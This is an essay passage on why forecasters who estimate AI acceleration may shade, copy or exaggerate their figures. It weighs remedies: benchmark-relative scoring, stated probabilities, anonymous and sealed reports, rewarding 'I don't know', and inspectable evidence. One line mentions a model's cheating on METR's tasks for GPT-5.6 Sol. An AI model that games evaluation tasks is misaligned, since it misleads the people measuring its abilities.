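Once monitors have scores, people will want to rank them, and a ranking brings back the contest. Suppose 20 monitors all think an event is 8% likely, and the one with the best Brier score wins a grant. If they all publish 8%, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of the grant. A monitor that publishes 7% wins outright if the event doesn't happen, which is 92% likely. The others have the same reason to undercut it, until everyone is publishing 0%. Each then has a 5% chance again, but a monitor that publishes any higher figure wins outright if the event happens, which is 8% likely. So although the scoring rule is proper, a monitor that expects the others to publish 8% has a better chance of winning if it publishes something else.

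Funders can avoid this by paying each monitor according to how its own score compares with a fixed benchmark, such as the score of someone who always repeats the prior. But they can't stop newspapers from ranking the monitors.

Short records are a bigger problem. A standard statistical test using only Brier scores would need more than 300 independent questions to have an even chance of telling a monitor that honestly publishes 8% from one that dishonestly publishes 2%. For numerical estimates like those in the running example, telling an honest monitor from one that shades its estimates would take about 70. A monitor that published an estimate of AI acceleration every quarter would need more than 17 years to reach 70, and nobody has yet established the true value for even one quarter.

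Evaluators can get more data by scoring monitors on related questions that resolve sooner, such as how AI models will perform on a benchmark. The evaluators should choose these questions, since a monitor that chose its own could pick easy ones. But a monitor could answer every scored question honestly and still skew its estimate of acceleration, which isn't scored.

Scoring a monitor against another monitor's later assessment, instead of the truth, can also reward shading. Suppose evaluators score the monitor in the running example against the figure that an equally good and honest monitor will publish next year. The second monitor will give half the weight to the prior of 1.2, so the first, which believes the factor is 1.6, should expect it to publish 1.4. The first monitor can then expect to score best by publishing 1.4, the same figure as a monitor that shades. Ottaviani and Sørensen show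 that random noise in the evaluators' measurement of the truth doesn't create this incentive, because the honest forecast of a noisy reading is the same as the honest forecast of the truth. Their result doesn't apply to the second monitor's estimate, because that estimate leans toward the prior. Evaluators who have to use a second monitor should score against its raw evidence.

### Saying how likely the danger is

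Publishing a probability helps even if nobody scores it, because the monitor no longer has to choose between warning and staying silent. The monitor in the blame model said nothing about any risk below 20%. If its job were to publish a number, it could report an 8% risk and let each reader decide whether to act.

Giving a probability also seems to reduce blame. In Study 9, Caviola and colleagues asked people to judge someone who had warned of a risk that didn't materialize. People thought the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had specified how likely the risk was. This fits the experiments on weather warnings, in which people were more likely to trust and follow advice that came with a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

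Stating a probability also changes what the audience argues about afterwards. Kat Woods makes this point in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. When a catastrophe doesn't happen, she wants people to ask how likely it is now and whether that is high enough to justify precautions, instead of concluding that the person who warned them has lost all credibility.

Study 9 covers only the case in which nothing happened. If a monitor says 5% and the disaster comes, critics may accuse it of playing down the danger, perhaps more harshly than if it had issued a plain warning. Publishing probabilities may therefore reduce the blame for false alarms but increase the blame for disasters the monitor had called unlikely. A monitor that feared the second kind of blame would round its small probabilities up.

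Stating a probability can also help an alarmist avoid being caught exaggerating. Someone who says 5% about everything will almost never look wrong, and if the true chance is 1%, the expected Brier penalty for each exaggeration is only 0.0016. Probabilities don't stop shading either, since a monitor can shade a probability as easily as any other figure.

### Anonymous reports

Anonymity is the most promising change because it should weaken shading, copying, exaggeration and the fear of blame all at once. Monitors have no reputation to protect in a report that nobody can trace to them. Caviola and colleagues found that people were more willing to warn when nobody would know their names, and they propose anonymous warning systems for experts. Such a system could publish each expert's estimate, arguments and field, and perhaps their type of employer.

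Ottaviani and Sørensen remark that anonymous surveys, which go back to the Livingston Survey of 1946, are based on the assumption that people answer more honestly when their names aren't attached. But they also cite Stark's 1997 paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, as confirming that forecasters in anonymous surveys face much the same incentives as those whose names are published.

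Stark's own summary doesn't go that far. The conflict between his results and Lamont's, described earlier, could equally count in favour of anonymity.

A better reason for doubt is that forecasters often seem to give anonymous surveys the same figures they publish elsewhere, so any distortion caused by reputation would carry over. *Biased surveys*, a later paper that tests for strategic motives in surveys of professional forecasters, models the forecasters as trying to make their figures differ from each other's.

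AI monitors would find it even harder to give one figure publicly and another anonymously. METR could hardly send 1.6 to an anonymous survey after publishing 1.8, because a leak would be far more embarrassing than either figure. The field is also so small that the evidence in a report can identify its author. An anonymous report that relied on Anthropic's internal data, for example, would have very few possible authors. Anonymity would probably work better for individual researchers, who are much more numerous and don't usually publish their own estimates.

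The main drawback of anonymity is the loss of any track record. Readers can't tell whether an anonymous warning comes from someone who is usually right, and evaluators can't score it. An organizer could give each forecaster a permanent pseudonym and publish the scores, but a pseudonym with a good record is also a reputation, and the forecaster would have a reason to shade their reports to protect it. That reason would be weaker than under a real name, because the forecaster's job wouldn't be at risk. Anonymity also hides material interests, so readers need to know at least whether a forecaster works for a laboratory.

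### Fixed dates and sealed reports

A monitor that chooses when to speak can stay silent or wait to see what others say. Evaluators can remove both options by asking every monitor the same questions on fixed dates, collecting the answers separately and publishing them together.

In the earlier example of two monitors with equally good evidence, monitor B hid its contrary evidence because copying A raised its expected rating from 33% to 56%. If B has to report before it sees A's answer, it must guess what A will say. Able monitors tend to see the same evidence, so B's own evidence is its best guide to both A's answer and the truth. B now expects a rating of 50% if it reports its evidence and 36% if it says the opposite, so it no longer has a reason to hide what it found.

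Sealed reports should also stop the sudden rushes of warnings that come from sharing blame. In the example with seven monitors, a change of two percentage points in one monitor's estimate determined whether all of them warned or none did. If they had all had to publish a probability on the same day, the audience would have seen almost the same average in both cases.

Caviola and colleagues suggest a similar routine, in which institutions regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including unlikely and speculative ones, and to say what should be done about each. They expect experts to fear blame less, because answering a routine question isn't raising an alarm. This is plausible, but they report no experiment testing it. The routine would also record when monitors saw no cause for alarm, which AI monitors currently get no credit for. If some questions stayed the same each time, evaluators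 could also check whether a monitor's revisions kept moving in the same direction.

Separate reports waste some information. A monitor whose own evidence points to 1.6 has to publish that figure, even if honestly learning from a colleague's report of 1.3 would have moved it to 1.53. A second round would solve this. Each monitor could revise its answer once the first answers are public, and evaluators could compare its first and second answers. A monitor that moved from 1.6 to 1.4 after seeing a single report of 1.3 would have to explain why it had moved so far.

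Even with the schedule, monitors would still be tempted to report what everyone expects, because they know what that is without seeing each other's reports. Publishing everything at once also makes a ranking easier to compile. And some dangers will need a warning before the next date, so monitors must be free to warn in between. Anyone who did so would be at least as exposed as the first person to warn is now, because readers would ask why the warning couldn't wait.

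### Rewarding "I don't know"

If monitors have to answer on a fixed date, some will have nothing to report and will be tempted to invent something. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) studies how to get experts to admit ignorance. Unlike the earlier models, its model includes questions that nobody could answer, however able.

An expert is either good or bad, and a question is either answerable or not. A good expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise knows that it isn't. A bad expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. The expert then gives one of two answers or says "I don't know". The person who asked makes a decision, and afterwards judges how likely the expert is to be good.

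Suppose half of monitors are good, 40% of questions are answerable and both answers are equally likely at the start. The table shows the average rating monitors without an answer would get if evaluators assumed everyone was honest.

| | Evaluators learn only the right answer | Evaluators also learn whether the question was answerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Good monitor says "I don't know"** | 38% | 50% |
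| **Good monitor guesses** | 69% | 0% |
| **Bad monitor says "I don't know"** | 38% | 30% |
| **Bad monitor guesses** | 69% | 20% |

If monitors are judged only on whether their answers are right, a monitor that doesn't know the answer will never admit it. A wrong guess reveals its ignorance, but so would an admission, and its rating is 38% either way. A right guess makes it look like an expert, so guessing is never worse for the monitor than admitting ignorance and may be better.

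The result depends on evaluators not treating a wrong guess as evidence that a monitor is bad. Backus and Little justify this assumption by pointing out that good and bad monitors who lack an answer have exactly the same reasons to guess. If evaluators could credibly threaten to think worse of monitors who guess wrong, honesty would sometimes be possible.

Checking whether a question was answerable changes monitors' incentives because good monitors already know whether it was. A good monitor that faces an impossible question can say "I don't know", knowing the check will excuse it, whereas any definite answer would discredit it. A bad monitor takes a risk by admitting ignorance, since it loses all credibility if the question turns out to have been answerable. In the example, it still does better to admit ignorance than to guess. If 70% of questions were answerable, bad monitors would be tempted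 to guess, but good ones would still be honest.

The admission halves the audience's expected squared error. Someone who knows that the two answers are equally likely can choose the midpoint between them, with an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for someone who trusts a guess and acts on it fully.

The most useful result for AI acceleration is that evaluators may often need to check only whether the question was answerable, not what the true answer was, as long as experts care even slightly about the quality of the decision. In the example, good monitors would always be honest, and bad monitors would admit ignorance four times out of five. We may never know whether the factor was 1.5 or 2 in a particular year, but other researchers could judge much sooner whether the available data could have distinguished the two.

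Backus and Little suggest peer review as one way of doing this. The reviewers would assess whether a study could have answered its question, but wouldn't try to answer it themselves. A reviewer of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could have examined the tasks and the model's cheating, and judged whether any competent team could have produced a robust time horizon from them. Backus and Little also think that organizations should often have experts manage other experts, instead of judging experts by results alone.

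Experts in this model know everything or nothing, but most real monitors have partial knowledge, and "I don't know" would be a poor summary of an estimate of 1.6 with a wide interval. Reviewers would have to judge whether the interval was about as narrow as the data allowed, which is harder and leaves more room for favouritism. In a small field, they may also be friends or rivals of the people they review, and a reviewer who hopes for lenient treatment next year has a reason to call a question unanswerable. Honesty about impossible questions also has a drawback, because good and bad monitors give the same answer and evaluators learn nothing about which monitors are good.

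### Evidence that others can inspect

All the models of reputation in which evaluators have to guess at a monitor's evidence assume that the evidence is private. If evaluators could see that the evidence pointed to 2.0, they would judge the evidence by how close 2.0 was to the truth, whatever figure the monitor published. Publishing 1.4 instead of 1.6 would no longer make the monitor look better, and a monitor with good evidence would not need to prove it with a bold figure.

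Open evidence protects monitors from blame as well. In Study 7, Caviola and colleagues found that people were more likely to warn of a risk if there was objective evidence for it, though the study doesn't show how much blame they would have received. If an astronomer reports an asteroid that others can also see, people can hardly accuse the astronomer of bad judgement if it misses. Warnings about AI acceleration rest on surveys, contested benchmarks and long chains of argument, so the audience has to trust the monitor's judgement, and blame is harder to escape.

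If monitors had to show their evidence, some of the distortion would move into their choice of evidence. A monitor that wanted to seem calm could select less alarming evidence and publish an honest estimate based on it. It might also leave out what it can't document, such as the impression its staff formed over eleven weeks inside a laboratory, even if that was its best evidence. It would keep benchmark scores because they are easy to publish, though they may be a weaker guide to acceleration than the interviews.

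Laboratories are the bigger obstacle, because they own much of the best evidence and might not let monitors in at all if they expected full publication. A compromise is to show the unredacted evidence to a few outside reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. They could say publicly whether it supports the monitor's figure, and whether it is strong enough to support one figure over others. Neither the laboratory nor the monitor should choose the reviewers.
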